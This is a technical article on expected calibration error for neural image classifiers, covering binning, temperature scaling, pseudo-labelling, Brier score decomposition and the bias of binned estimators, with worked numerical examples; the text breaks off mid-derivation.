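# Expected calibration error for neural classifiers: binning, estimator bias and the effect of semi-supervised training

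## Confidence and calibration in an image classifier

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well a classifier's probabilities match its results. Most modern classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes, attach a probability to each answer, such as 0.9 that a photograph shows a cat. About nine in ten of the answers given at 0.9 should be correct, and if only seven in ten are, the classifier is overconfident. ECE summarizes the gaps between probability and accuracy in one number, which researchers estimate by sorting a finite set of test predictions into bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used ECE as its main measure, and it is still the conventional metric in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026).

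Calibration matters in practice because decisions depend on predicted probabilities. Suppose a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) explain in *Classifier Calibration* that the best rule is then to raise the alarm only when the probability of the event exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. This rule works only if events predicted with probability 0.8 happen 80% of the time.

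### From an image to a confidence

An image classifier here is a neural network that assigns each image to one of K classes. It takes the image as an array of pixel values and passes it through layers of arithmetic whose weights are learned in training. The last layer outputs a raw score for each class. These scores, z₁ to z_K, are called logits and can be any real numbers. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

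A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponentials make every entry positive, and the division makes the entries add up to one. For example, suppose the classes cat, dog and fox have logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.2, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits therefore leaves the probabilities the same, while doubling all three also doubles the differences and raises the cat's probability to 0.86.

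Confidence is the probability a classifier gives to the class it predicts, here 0.66. It is the largest of K numbers that sum to one, so it cannot fall below 1/K. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Each image has its own confidence, but accuracy has to be measured over a set of images, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring calibration. Softmax does not ensure calibration, because it turns any K numbers into output that has the form of a probability distribution, whatever the network has learned.

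### Perfect calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated when, at every level of confidence, the share of correct predictions equals the confidence. In symbols:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Guo and colleagues give the standard example that if a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, we expect 80 to be correct. This is an average, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier will not get exactly 80 right each time. The number correct has a standard deviation of 4, so 76 or 84 would be unremarkable.

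The probability in the definition is over the whole distribution of images that the classifier might receive, which is never fully available. Confidence also varies continuously, so a test set may contain only one prediction with a confidence of exactly 0.8137, and the observed accuracy at that confidence is then either 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues point out that the probability in the definition therefore cannot be computed from a finite sample, so every practical measure of calibration approximates it.

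Calibration is a property of a model over a dataset, never of one prediction. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) starts its definition with this point. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate it with an explanation that the UK Met Office used to give of its rain forecasts. An 80% forecast is judged by whether rain fell on about 80% of a long run of days with that forecast, so one dry day does not make it wrong.

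This definition covers only the top class, and Silva Filho and colleagues stress that it is the weakest of three notions of calibration in use. A stricter one requires the probabilities for each class to be right separately, and the strictest applies to the whole vector of probabilities. Suppose a ten-class network predicts "cat" 100 times and "dog" 100 times, always with confidence 0.8, and 90 of the "cat" predictions and 70 of the "dog" predictions are correct. Overall, 160 of the 200 predictions are correct, which is exactly 80%, so the network passes the weakest test even though it is underconfident when it predicts "cat" and overconfident when it predicts "dog". The usual ECE measures calibration only in this weakest sense, so it cannot detect errors that cancel in this way.

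A well-calibrated classifier can still be a poor one. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. That forecaster is well calibrated but, in their words, "clearly useless". Similarly, suppose an image classifier predicts "cat" with confidence 0.1 for every image in a test set with ten equally common classes. It is perfectly calibrated because it is right 10% of the time, but its error rate is 90%. A report of calibration should therefore include accuracy too.

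### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. It groups the test predictions into bins by confidence, for instance ten bins each 0.1 wide, and plots each bin's accuracy on the vertical axis against its average confidence on the horizontal axis. The points for a calibrated classifier lie on or near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, as in a bin with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7. Points above it mean that the classifier is right more often than its confidence implies.

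Machine-learning papers, including that of Guo and colleagues, tend to credit the reliability diagram to DeGroot and Fienberg's 1983 work on comparing forecasters, but meteorologists had been comparing forecast probabilities with observed frequencies for much longer. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920, with 123 rain forecasts in ten bins. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53%, and 7 of the 31 between 20 and 29%, or 23%. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau did the same with 85 forecasts and five bins. Rain followed no more than half the forecasts in any bin, even the top one, which held forecasts of 80% and above, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. Murphy and Winkler later reported, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability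 Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, later applied this check to a range of machine learning methods and found that the neural networks of that time were well calibrated. It was therefore a surprise when Guo and colleagues found twelve years later that newer, more accurate networks were overconfident.

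Reliability diagrams do not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images. Many authors print a histogram of the confidences alongside. Some older diagrams plot each point at the centre of its bin, and Silva Filho and colleagues show that this can move a perfectly calibrated classifier off the diagonal by as much as half a bin's width. Plotting each point at its bin's average confidence avoids the problem.

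Problems caused by the choice of bins are harder to correct. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one season of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different, though they used the same forecasts and weather data. ECE sorts predictions into bins in the same way.

### Cross-entropy and temperature scaling

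Networks learn by adjusting their weights to reduce a loss, a number that scores how bad the current predictions are. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy. For one image it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class y, and training adds or averages this over the images:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If the classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11. If it assigns 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

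Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. Suppose a large group of indistinguishable images is 80% cats and 20% dogs. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 on them. Raising that probability to 0.95 increases the average loss to 0.64, because the loss on the dog images rises sharply, and lowering it to 0.6 increases the average to 0.59. This property applies to the expected loss over the whole distribution, but a network trains on a finite set of images that a large model can fit almost perfectly, so it can still end up overconfident.

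Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. After training, one divides all the logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

With T = 1, nothing changes. In the example with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.66 to 0.50. The confidence approaches 1/K as T grows and 1 as T shrinks towards zero.

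Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class or the accuracy, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only method with this property among linear corrections, which can multiply the logits by a whole matrix and add an offset to each. However, a temperature above 1 lowers the confidence on every image, including images on which the network was not confident enough.

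To choose T, one freezes the trained network and finds the value that minimises cross-entropy on labelled images held out from training. The search is easy because T is the only number to fit. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss is convex in 1/T, so any local minimum is also the global one, and that a single best value exists as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out images. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T goes to zero, which drives every confidence towards 1. They consider this a real worry when the held-out set is small.

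### Training on unlabelled images

Labelling images takes human time, and in fields such as medicine it takes experts' time. Semi-supervised training therefore combines a few labelled images with many unlabelled ones. In pseudo-labelling, a common form, the network predicts a class for an unlabelled image, and that prediction (the pseudo-label) becomes the training target. Nobody checks the pseudo-labels, and the network's own confidence is the main available sign that one is correct, so many methods keep only those with confidence above a threshold, say 0.95. If the network were calibrated on the unlabelled images, at least 95% of the pseudo-labels it kept would be right. *CaliMatch* (2025) extends this bound to networks with calibration error η, whose accuracy above a threshold τ is at least τ − η. An overconfident network lets more wrong pseudo-labels through, and training on them makes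 it more confident in the same mistakes. This loop cannot be detected from confidence alone, as *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results for Semi-Supervised 3D Medical Image Segmentation?* (2026) observes, because the wrong answers come to look as certain as the right ones. In *CalibrateMix*, Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two popular methods, FixMatch and FlexMatch, and found that predictions with confidence above 0.9 were correct less than 65% of the time on a standard 100-class image dataset.

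### The image datasets

That set was CIFAR-100, one of six public datasets that provide most of the evidence about semi-supervised calibration. The sizes below for CIFAR, SVHN and ImageNet are the ones Guo and colleagues used.

- CIFAR-10 consists of small colour images, 32 pixels square, in 10 classes, with 50,000 images for training and validation and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format and the same sizes but 100 classes, which leaves far fewer images for each.
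- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains cropped photographs of house numbers from Google Street View, with 26,032 test images.
- STL-10 has 10 classes, a small labelled set and a large set of images that come without labels.
- EuroSAT contains satellite images in 10 categories of uneven size.
- ImageNet is by far the largest, with 1.3 million training images of natural scenes in 1,000 classes and 25,000 test images.

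All of these datasets except STL-10 come with labels, so researchers simulate scarcity by hiding most of them. Rahman and colleagues kept between 4 and 400 labels per class on the smaller datasets and 10% of the labels on ImageNet. In *Do not trust what you trust*, Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) used as few as 200 labels for all of CIFAR-100, or two per class. Guo and colleagues had set aside 5,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images to fit the temperature, 25 times as many labelled images as Mishra and colleagues used for training in that case.

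## How expected calibration error is computed

The definition of perfect calibration compares accuracy with confidence at every level of confidence. To turn it into one number, one takes the size of the gap at each level and averages it over the confidences that the classifier produces. The result is the true calibration error:

$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,P(\text{correct} \mid \hat p) - \hat p\,\big|\,\Big]$$

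Here p̂ is the confidence on a randomly chosen image. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, point out that the value depends both on the curve relating accuracy to confidence and on how often each confidence occurs. Suppose accuracy at confidence c is c², a curve they use as an illustration. If the confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the average gap is 1/6, or about 0.17. With the same curve, if all the confidences are 0.95, the gap is 0.95 − 0.9025, or about 0.05.

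Nobody knows this curve for a real network, so researchers estimate it in bins. The name "expected calibration error" and the binned formula come from Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, who used both in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) and again in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). They wanted to compare methods that correct a classifier's probabilities after training. In one of their simulations, a classifier with 99% accuracy had an ECE of 0.14. Their correction method reduced this to 0.00, to two decimals, and left the accuracy at 99%.

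### The steps

Guo and colleagues applied the formula to the top class of a network with any number of classes, and in most papers ECE now refers to this version. For n labelled test images, it is computed as follows.

1. Run the network on each image. Record its confidence and whether the predicted class is correct.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals of equal width, usually 10 or 15, and put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence. Each interval includes its upper end, so with ten bins a confidence of exactly 0.8 belongs to the bin from 0.7 to 0.8.
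3. For each bin Bₘ, compute the accuracy, acc(Bₘ), and the mean confidence, conf(Bₘ).
4. Take the absolute difference between the two, multiply it by the share of all predictions that fall in the bin, and add up the results.

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Empty bins add nothing. Some bins are always empty, because a two-class network, for example, never has a confidence below 0.5.

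The word "expected" is a little misleading. The true calibration error is an expectation, but ECE is calculated from a finite sample and can be systematically too high or too low. Roelofs et al. and Silva Filho et al. prefer to read the E as "estimated".

The 2015 formula also differs from the one above in what it bins. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues had only two classes, and they binned the predicted probability of the positive class and compared it with the share of positives. This choice can change the ECE of a two-class network. Suppose the earlier network, with 100 "cat" and 100 "dog" predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 90 and 70 were correct, had only those two classes. Its ECE is zero if we bin top-class confidence. If we bin the probability of "cat" instead, the ECE is 0.1, because 90% were cats where that probability was 0.8 and 30% were cats where it was 0.2. Top-class calibration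 is therefore a weaker condition even with two classes, although some papers state that all notions of calibration coincide in that case.

### A worked example

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins.

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
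| 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |

The ECE is 0.010 + 0.015 + 0.055 = 0.08. As a check, multiplying each bin's mean confidence by its size gives the number of correct answers that the confidence implies, which is 11, 22.5 and 47.5 for the three bins. The actual numbers are 12, 21 and 42. The absolute differences are 1, 1.5 and 5.5, which add up to 8, and dividing by the 100 predictions gives 0.08.

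The top bin contributes more than two thirds of the total because it has the largest gap and holds half of the predictions. Expected calibration error uses the absolute value of each gap, so it does not show whether the network is overconfident or underconfident in a given bin. The table, like a reliability diagram, shows that the network is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two.

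With a single bin, the same predictions have a mean confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.75, so the ECE falls to 0.06. It falls because the extra correct answer in the lowest bin now offsets part of the shortfall in the others. Merging only the two upper bins would leave the ECE at 0.08, because both are overconfident and their errors don't cancel. The single-bin figure is still informative as a minimum. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove, in effect, that the overall difference between mean confidence and accuracy never exceeds the true calibration error.

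### Worst-case and squared gaps

ECE gives the average gap, but someone who relies on a network in a high-risk setting may want to know the worst one. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues therefore defined the maximum calibration error alongside ECE:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

In the example, the maximum calibration error is 0.11. This measure ignores how many predictions a bin holds, and Silva Filho and colleagues warn that one prediction can decide the result. If the network made one more prediction, with confidence 0.35, and got it wrong, the ECE would rise from 0.080 to 0.083, while the maximum calibration error would rise from 0.11 to 0.35.

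A compromise between the average gap and the maximum gap is to average the squared gaps with the same weights and take the square root. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) uses this as its main definition of calibration error. Roelofs and colleagues chose it for their experiments because it responds more strongly to very badly calibrated predictions, which tend to do more harm. In the example, this error is √0.0073, or 0.085, which is close to the ECE because the gaps are of similar size. It can be much larger than the ECE when the gaps vary. A network with a gap of 0.08 on every prediction and one with a gap of 0.8 on a tenth of its predictions and none on the rest both have an ECE of 0.08, but the squared version gives 0.08 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

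These are all versions of one measure, in which the gaps are raised to a power before averaging. Wenger and colleagues prove that the error never decreases as the power increases, which is consistent with the values of 0.08, 0.085 and 0.11 here. Absolute and squared calibration errors are therefore not comparable, even on the same predictions.

### Calibration class by class

The usual ECE uses only the top-class confidence, which is enough for deciding whether to trust a network's answer but not when the other probabilities matter too. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. ECE would measure the calibration of only the 50%, but the doctor also needs the 10% to be right.

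Class-wise ECE covers this case. For each class in turn, one bins the probability that the network gave to that class on every image, including the images where another class won, and compares it with how often the class occurred. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, average the results over the K classes:

$$\text{classwise-ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{freq}_k(B_{m,k}) - \text{prob}_k(B_{m,k})\,\big|$$

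Here freqₖ is the share of images in the bin that belong to class k, and probₖ is the mean predicted probability of class k over all images in the bin. Kumar and colleagues define a squared version that weights each class separately, so that errors on an aggressive cancer can count for more than errors on a harmless condition. They call it the marginal calibration error (MCE), but in other papers MCE can mean maximum calibration error.

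The choice between ECE and its class-wise version mattered for a wide residual network that Kull and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and corrected by temperature scaling. They drew 10,000 sets of artificial labels from the network's own probabilities, so that it was calibrated for those labels by construction. Of these sets, 170 (1.7%) gave a higher ECE than the real labels did. At their 1% threshold, they therefore could not reject the hypothesis that the network's confidence was calibrated, though they would have at the more common 5% threshold. The class-wise version of the test rejected calibration (p < 0.0001). In every bin, the probabilities were too high for one class and too low for another. Temperature scaling cannot correct this because it adjusts one parameter for all classes.

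The upper bound on class-wise ECE shrinks as the number of classes, K, grows. The absolute differences between a predicted probability vector and the one-hot label add up to at most 2, so the average over classes cannot exceed 2/K. This limit is 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on ImageNet, so a small class-wise ECE on a dataset with many classes may not indicate good calibration.

A classifier can pass the class-wise test and still fail the ordinary one. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 predictions over three classes in which every class is calibrated separately, yet the 20 predictions with confidence 0.4 are right only 7 times (35%). The class-wise test groups all images on which a given class received 0.4, while the ordinary test uses only those on which 0.4 was the largest probability, so the two groups can have different accuracies.

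### Calibration of the full probability vector

The strictest notion treats the whole vector as the prediction. If a network outputs (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for ten images, then one should belong to class 1, two to class 2 and seven to class 3, to use the example in *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025). In general:

$$P(\text{class} = k \mid \hat{\mathbf p} = \mathbf q) = q_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every vector } \mathbf q$$

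Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) show in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* that a network can pass both weaker tests and fail this one. Their example has three classes and six equally common outputs, one for each ordering of the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Each class therefore receives each probability in two of the six outputs, and the table shows how often the class actually occurs in each of those two.

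| Probability given to the class | Class 1 occurs | Class 2 occurs | Class 3 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 0 | 0.2 and 0 | 0.1 both times |
| 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.3 both times |
| 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.6 both times |

The confidence is always 0.6, and the top class is right 60% of the time on average. Each class is calibrated too, because the two frequencies in every cell average to the probability in the first column. But none of the six outputs matches the actual class frequencies. For example, when the network outputs (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the actual frequencies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6).

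Whether this matters depends on the use. Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe a car whose camera system assigns 90% to "no creature" and the remaining 10% to either "person" or "animal". The confidence is the same in both cases, but the car might need to act differently. However, *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) describes full-vector errors as notoriously hard to estimate and possibly stricter than necessary in practice.

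Cutting each class probability into ten intervals gives about 92,400 possible bins for a ten-class problem, more than nine times the number of test images in CIFAR-10. With 100 classes, there are about four trillion. Almost every bin would be empty or hold one image. According to *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021), this measure is almost never used in practice.

### What a low ECE leaves out

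None of these variants measures whether a classifier can tell images apart. The classifier described earlier, with a confidence of 0.1 on every image from ten equally common classes, has an ECE of zero on a balanced test set and near zero on a random sample. It must also give each of the other nine classes 0.1, so its class-wise error is zero too and it satisfies the full-vector definition. Ranking by ECE alone would place it above the network in the worked example, which is right 75% of the time and has an ECE of 0.08.

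The constant classifier is one extreme of a large class of calibrated classifiers. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that one can build a calibrated classifier from any feature of the image by reporting how often each class occurs among images with the same value of that feature. For example, a classifier that reported one set of class frequencies for images with blue backgrounds and another for all other images would be perfectly calibrated. It would be slightly more informative than the constant classifier and far less informative than a good network, but ECE could not distinguish the three if the good network were also calibrated.

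### Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss, which is the cross-entropy averaged over the test images, does distinguish them, and so does the Brier score. Brier introduced the score in his 1950 paper on rain forecasts. For one image it is

$$\text{BS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - y_k)^2$$

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. It runs from 0, for a prediction that is certain and right, to 2, for one that is certain and wrong. Many authors halve it. Like log loss, it is strictly proper, so on average nothing beats reporting the true probabilities.

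The constant classifier has an ECE of zero, and so does a network that gives its top class a probability of 0.8, splits the rest evenly over the other nine classes, and is right 80% of the time, with its errors also spread evenly over those nine. The Brier score is 0.90 for the constant classifier and 0.36 for the network, and the log loss is 2.30 for the constant classifier and 0.94 for the network. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. Log loss has no upper limit, so a single image whose correct class received a probability near zero can dominate the average, whereas an image's Brier score cannot exceed 2.

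The Brier score splits into a part for calibration and a part for refinement, which is how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes. The derivation is short if one scores only whether the top class was right. Take a group of predictions with the same confidence s, of which a share c is correct, and let y be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Write s − y as (s − c) + (c − y) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because y averages to c, which leaves

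$$\text{average of } (s-y)^2 = \underbrace{(s-c)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{c(1-c)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

For each group of predictions, the calibration part is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The refinement part is zero when the predictions are all correct or all incorrect, and largest when half are correct. The full score is the sum of the two parts, averaged over the groups and weighted by group size.

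In the worked example, if every prediction has its bin's mean confidence, the calibration part is 0.0073, the same mean squared gap as before. The refinement part is 0.1782, and the total is 0.1855, so miscalibration accounts for only 4% of the score. If the network had reported a confidence of 0.75 on all 100 predictions, it would have scored 0.1875 with an ECE of zero. Its varying confidences are therefore barely more useful than a constant, which the ECE of 0.08 does not show.

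Meteorologists usually split the refinement part further, following Murphy's 1973 decomposition, and write it as uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, and resolution is the improvement over that score once the forecasts have been corrected. In this example, the refinement part is 0.1875 − 0.0093. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the calibration part and the resolution are each a difference between two Brier scores. For instance, the calibration part is the improvement in score from replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its group. He also explains that the parts often fail to add up when confidences vary within a bin because the binned calculation scores the bin averages instead of the original forecasts.

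The same split works for the full vector of predicted probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with ten images and three classes. Four images are predicted (0.9, 0.1, 0) and have observed class frequencies of (0.75, 0.25, 0). The other six are predicted (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and have observed frequencies of (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). The Brier score is 0.712, the sum of a calibration loss of 0.195 and a refinement loss of 0.517. Log loss also splits, into a calibration loss of 0.29 and a refinement loss of 0.83. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the result to every proper score.

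The two parts call for different remedies. Statistical correction after training can reduce the calibration part, but Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, note that it cannot improve resolution. Improving resolution requires a model that tells the cases apart better.

*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) notes that the Brier score is also an upper bound on the mean squared calibration gap, because refinement is never negative. The bound is tight only for very accurate models. In the worked example, the resulting bound on the root-mean-square gap is 0.43, while the actual gap is 0.085.

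A proper score cannot replace ECE, however. Vaicenavicius and colleagues object that such scores do not measure calibration directly, and that different proper scores can rank the same models differently. A network whose Brier score improves during training may have become more accurate but worse calibrated. Some recent work reports both kinds of measure. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several hospitals, gives the ECE and the maximum calibration error along with the Brier score and its three parts.

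## Why the binned estimate can be too low or too high

ECE can be lower or higher than the true calibration error. Treating all the predictions in a bin as one group can hide miscalibration, so it can only lower the estimate. Testing on a finite number of images adds chance differences between accuracy and confidence, which raise the estimate on average.

To separate the two effects, it helps to define the binned error, which is the value ECE would settle at if the bins stayed the same and the test set grew without limit. Estimator bias is the average ECE over repeated test sets minus the true calibration error (TCE), and it splits into two parts:

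$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] - \text{TCE}}_{\text{estimator bias}} = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] - \text{binned error}\big)}_{\text{zero or positive}} + \underbrace{\big(\text{binned error} - \text{TCE}\big)}_{\text{zero or negative}}$$

*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) divides the estimate's bias into statistical bias, which comes from having finite data, and binning bias, which comes from using bins.

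### Opposite gaps inside a bin

Suppose a bin runs from 0.8 to 0.9. Half of its predictions have confidence 0.81 and are right 91% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.89 and are right 79% of the time. The network is off by 0.10 at both levels, so the true calibration error is 0.10. But the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the binned error is zero. More test images would not help, because the two gaps have opposite signs and cancel when averaged over the bin.

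In general, let g be the gap between accuracy and confidence at a given confidence:

$$g(\hat p) = P(\text{correct} \mid \hat p) - \hat p$$

The gap for a whole bin is the average of g over the predictions in it. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so

$$\text{binned error} = \sum_{m} P(B_m)\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid B_m]\,\big| \;\le\; \sum_{m} P(B_m)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|g|\,\big|\,B_m\big] = \text{TCE}$$

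Kumar and colleagues prove this for the squared error and every other power of 1 or more. The two sides are equal when g does not change sign within any bin.

Splitting a bin can reduce cancellation but never increase it. In the example, a boundary at 0.85 would raise the binned error to the full 0.10. But using more bins can also move the existing boundaries, which can increase cancellation. Suppose half the predictions have confidence 0.88 and accuracy 0.98, and the other half have confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.82. Ten equal-width bins separate the two groups at 0.9 and give a binned error of 0.10. With 15 equal-width bins, both groups fall in the bin between 0.867 and 0.933, and the binned error drops to zero.

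For any set of bins, Kumar and colleagues construct a two-class problem in which the true error is at least 0.49 but the binned error is zero. All the predicted probabilities lie very close to 0.5, and within each bin, every case below a certain point is positive and every case above it is negative. The binned error is zero because the average prediction in each bin matches the fraction of positives. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives a milder example for models that predict a continuous quantity. The miscalibration oscillates 50 times across the range from 0 to 1, and the true error is 0.127. With 50 equal bins, each bin would cover one full cycle, so the binned error would be zero.

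Accuracy falls as confidence rises in most of these examples, which would be odd in a trained network, but errors can also cancel when accuracy rises with confidence. If half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.81 and are right 75% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.89 and are right 95% of the time, the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are again both 0.85, while the true error is 0.06.

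No estimator can rule out hidden gaps without assumptions about the data. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state a version of this for the squared error in two-class problems. If a model's predicted probabilities cover some interval around a value c, the average of any estimator is off by at least c(1 − c)/2 in the worst case, or 0.125 at c = 0.5, however large the test set. They regard these worst cases as pathological because the gap usually varies smoothly with the predicted probability. Futami and Fujisawa assume explicitly that accuracy changes at most L times as fast as confidence, in which case M equal-width bins can hide at most (1 + L)/M. With L = 1 and 15 bins, this limit is about 0.13, which is a weak guarantee.

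There is some evidence that wide bins hide calibration error in real networks. Kumar and colleagues took an ImageNet network with 64.3% accuracy and corrected its confidence with Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve. They fitted the curve on 20,000 images, set the bin boundaries on another 5,000 and measured the square root of the squared calibration error on the remaining 25,000. This error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. Ordinary ECE also rose. On CIFAR-10, the results for ordinary ECE were inconclusive because the error bars were too wide. Wenger and colleagues also found that using 15 bins underestimated the error for some combinations of dataset and model. However, adding bins also adds sampling noise, which raises the estimate, so a rise in ECE alone does not show how much error the wider bins were hiding.

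### When the bins hardly matter

Cancellation requires gaps of both signs. If a network is overconfident in every bin, all the differences in the ECE formula have the same sign, and the absolute values can be dropped:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

If the differences between outcome and predicted probability add up to a total of the same sign in every bin, the binned ECE does not depend on where the bin boundaries lie. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of ECE for two-class problems that shows why. It divides each bin's total by the size of the whole test set, takes the absolute value and sums the results over the bins. When the totals all have the same sign, this sum equals the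 absolute value of the total over all predictions, divided by the size of the test set.

In the earlier example, accuracy is c² at confidence c. With confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the mean confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.583. The difference, 1/6, is the true calibration error computed before. Any set of bins gives 1/6 when data are unlimited, because c² is below c throughout this range.

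When some bins are overconfident and others are underconfident, ECE is larger than the overall difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Let O be the total weighted gap of the overconfident bins and U that of the underconfident bins. ECE is O + U and the overall difference is |O − U|, so ECE is larger by twice the smaller of O and U. In the worked example with 100 predictions, O was 0.07 and U was 0.01, which gives an ECE of 0.08 and an overall difference of 0.06.

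If a paper's ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, no bin was underconfident, and merging bins would not have changed the ECE. Finer bins might still reveal underconfidence.

*V-ECE* (2026) generalizes the point. Estimating the average absolute gap requires knowing only whether the network is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level, because averaging the data then gives the size of the gap. Mistakes about the sign are likely only where the gap is small, so they add little error to the estimate.

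In a badly overconfident network, the gaps between confidence and accuracy probably nearly all have the same sign. The semi-supervised networks of Rahman and colleagues are likely examples. Temperature scaling removes most of the overall overconfidence, and the remaining gaps are more likely to have both signs, so they can cancel within a bin. The choice of bins therefore matters most for networks that have already been recalibrated.

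### Chance gaps in a finite test set

A perfectly calibrated network has a true calibration error of zero and a binned error of zero. Its ECE will still almost always be positive, because ECE is zero only when every bin contains exactly the expected number of correct predictions. Surpluses in some bins cannot offset shortfalls in others, because ECE adds absolute values.

The average size of this effect is easy to approximate. Suppose a bin holds nₘ predictions, all with confidence p. Each is correct with probability p, so the bin's accuracy has mean p and standard deviation

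$$\sigma_m = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}}$$

If nₘ is large enough, the gap between accuracy and confidence is roughly normally distributed around zero. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap in the bin is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi\, n_m}}$$

With M equal-mass bins, each bin holds n/M predictions and has weight 1/M. If p is about the same in all of them, the weighted sum is

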